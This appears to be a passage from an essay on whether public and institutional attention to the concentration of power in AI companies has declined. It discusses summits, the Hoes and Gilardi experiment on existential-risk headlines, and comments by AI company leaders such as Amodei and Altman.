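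Technology companies were citing competition with China as an argument against antitrust law well before ChatGPT. Zuckerberg's notes for his 2018 Senate testimony included a warning that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). This argument directly shifts the debate from who should hold power to who will win.

International meetings also moved away from restraint. *Architecture Without an Architect* (Chesterman, 2026) describes the change from the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in 2023 to a 2025 meeting on "AI Action", which many attendees thought was closer to a trade show. Britain and the United States dropped "safety" from the names of their AI safety institutes in 2025. The loss of that word is only indirect evidence that anyone stopped asking who should control AI, because a summit about safety is not necessarily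 about power.

The subject was prominent at other meetings. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the United Nations agency for telecommunications, calls the concentration of power a "recurring theme" among its panelists and devotes a section to it. George Papandreou, a former prime minister of Greece, complained there that governments have less power than people think because big corporations influence politics. The subject had not disappeared from official discussion, although panelists at a UN event are a select group and nobody had to act on what they said.

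### An experiment on distraction

Schneier and Sanders, like the AI Now Institute, argue that talk of AI catastrophe draws attention away from corporate power. In a related experiment, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether warnings that AI could destroy humanity make people care less about harms such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs (*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*).

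Three online studies in 2024 had 10,800 participants. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the results.

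Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. The researchers asked whether AI was capable of causing each outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how significant its impact would be if it occurred.

The frightening headlines raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a 5-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The same rating for immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 and 0.12 points, though the second increase could easily be chance. In every group in the third study, people thought AI more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and thought the immediate harms more likely.

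One result pointed toward distraction, but the third study did not repeat it. In the second study, people who had read the frightening headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a scale from 1 to 10. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of hypotheses tested. Without that correction, testing 24 hypotheses at the usual 5% level would produce about one false positive on average, even if there were no real effects. In the third study, the difference was 0.11 points in the other direction and well within chance.

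This is good evidence that people can worry about two things at once, and experts can too. *Why They're Worried* (2023) asked signatories of that year's open letter for a pause in AI development why they had signed, and some mentioned the concentration of power in a few companies.

But the experiment tests different concerns from those in the crowding-out claim. Its participants read about extinction and rated harms such as bias and job losses. A direct test would show some people headlines about who is winning the race, such as OpenAI overtaking Anthropic or America beating China, and then ask everyone whether a few companies have too much power over AI and whether the government should limit it.

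Even that would test only individuals, who can worry more about extinction without worrying less about Google. A Senate committee has limited time, so hearings on biological weapons leave less of it for market power. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that Hoes and Gilardi's results leave open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention.

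Polls on trust in AI companies cannot settle whether the public pays less attention to concentrated power than it used to. Someone who distrusts OpenAI may be thinking of wrong answers or stolen data, and may never have considered how much power the company has. To measure a change in attention, a pollster would need to ask people every year how worried they are that a few companies control AI, and have them rank that worry against others.

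### When the companies' leaders raise the subject

Some of the most widely reported warnings about concentrated power in 2026 came from people who hold it. In February, Amodei said on a podcast that he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable with the amount of concentration of power" in the industry. He said it had happened "almost overnight, almost by accident", and that there was some randomness in who ended up leading the companies. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort* (Angelo, 2026) connects the remark with Amodei's January essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, which warned of personal fortunes in the trillions and the political influence they would bring.

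According to *Sam Altman identifies two biggest risks facing AI's future* (Revell, 2026), Altman warned in September that losing control of AI's alignment or concentrating too much power could derail progress in AI, and he welcomed a federal safety framework.

These statements are evidence against a strong form of the attention version. They led to headlines about concentrated power in Fortune and Fox Business, whose readers may never have heard of the AI Now Institute. A chief executive who calls his own industry's power a danger also makes it harder for a politician to dismiss the idea as hostile to business.

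Amodei denies that such warnings are good marketing and says they are "not in our commercial interest". Schneier and Sanders argue that warnings of danger are good marketing, because a dangerous product sounds powerful. Their argument applies less well to warnings about concentrated power. A bank may be impressed that Claude can find flaws in any operating system, but it has no reason to buy more of Claude just because Anthropic's chief executive thinks he has too much influence. The warning could still benefit Anthropic by earning him the trust of regulators.

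The leaders have more influence over how people define the problem. Some of the concentration was deliberate, including the special share that gave Anthropic's founders half the votes later the same year. Treating it as an accident implies that nobody has to reverse a decision. Altman's federal framework might do a lot about alignment but very little about concentrated power, since a company can pass every safety test and still keep its best model to itself. In November, he and Brockman presented competition as a protection against concentrated power, which would make OpenAI's race with Anthropic part of the remedy.

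In another dispute that month, the question became whether humans or AI should make decisions. On 25 November Axios reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. Altman and Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, both said humans should stay in charge, without naming Anthropic. According to Newsweek, Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and said that AI should stay subject to democratic processes. He distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car.

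The dispute was about power and reached a large audience, but it set humans against machines, and almost everyone can side with the humans. "Humans in charge" would describe a world where elected parliaments control AI as well as it would describe one where Altman, Wang and Amodei do. Chesterman makes a similar objection to the word "we", which appears more than 400 times in a book under review on the global governance of AI. Using it lumps together states, international institutions and companies, which have different kinds of power and may not want the same things. Amodei was more useful when he mentioned democratic processes, because he at least said who should decide, which the general talk of humans did not.

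Critics of the companies would probably have struggled to get this much coverage for the subject by themselves. The drawback is that the discussion tends to start from remedies the companies' leaders find acceptable. Journalists could push it further by asking each leader which of his own powers he would give up. Amodei has a clear answer about money, since he and his co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. If asked about votes, he can point to the trust that elects most of Anthropic's board, but he would also have to explain why the founders needed a special share.
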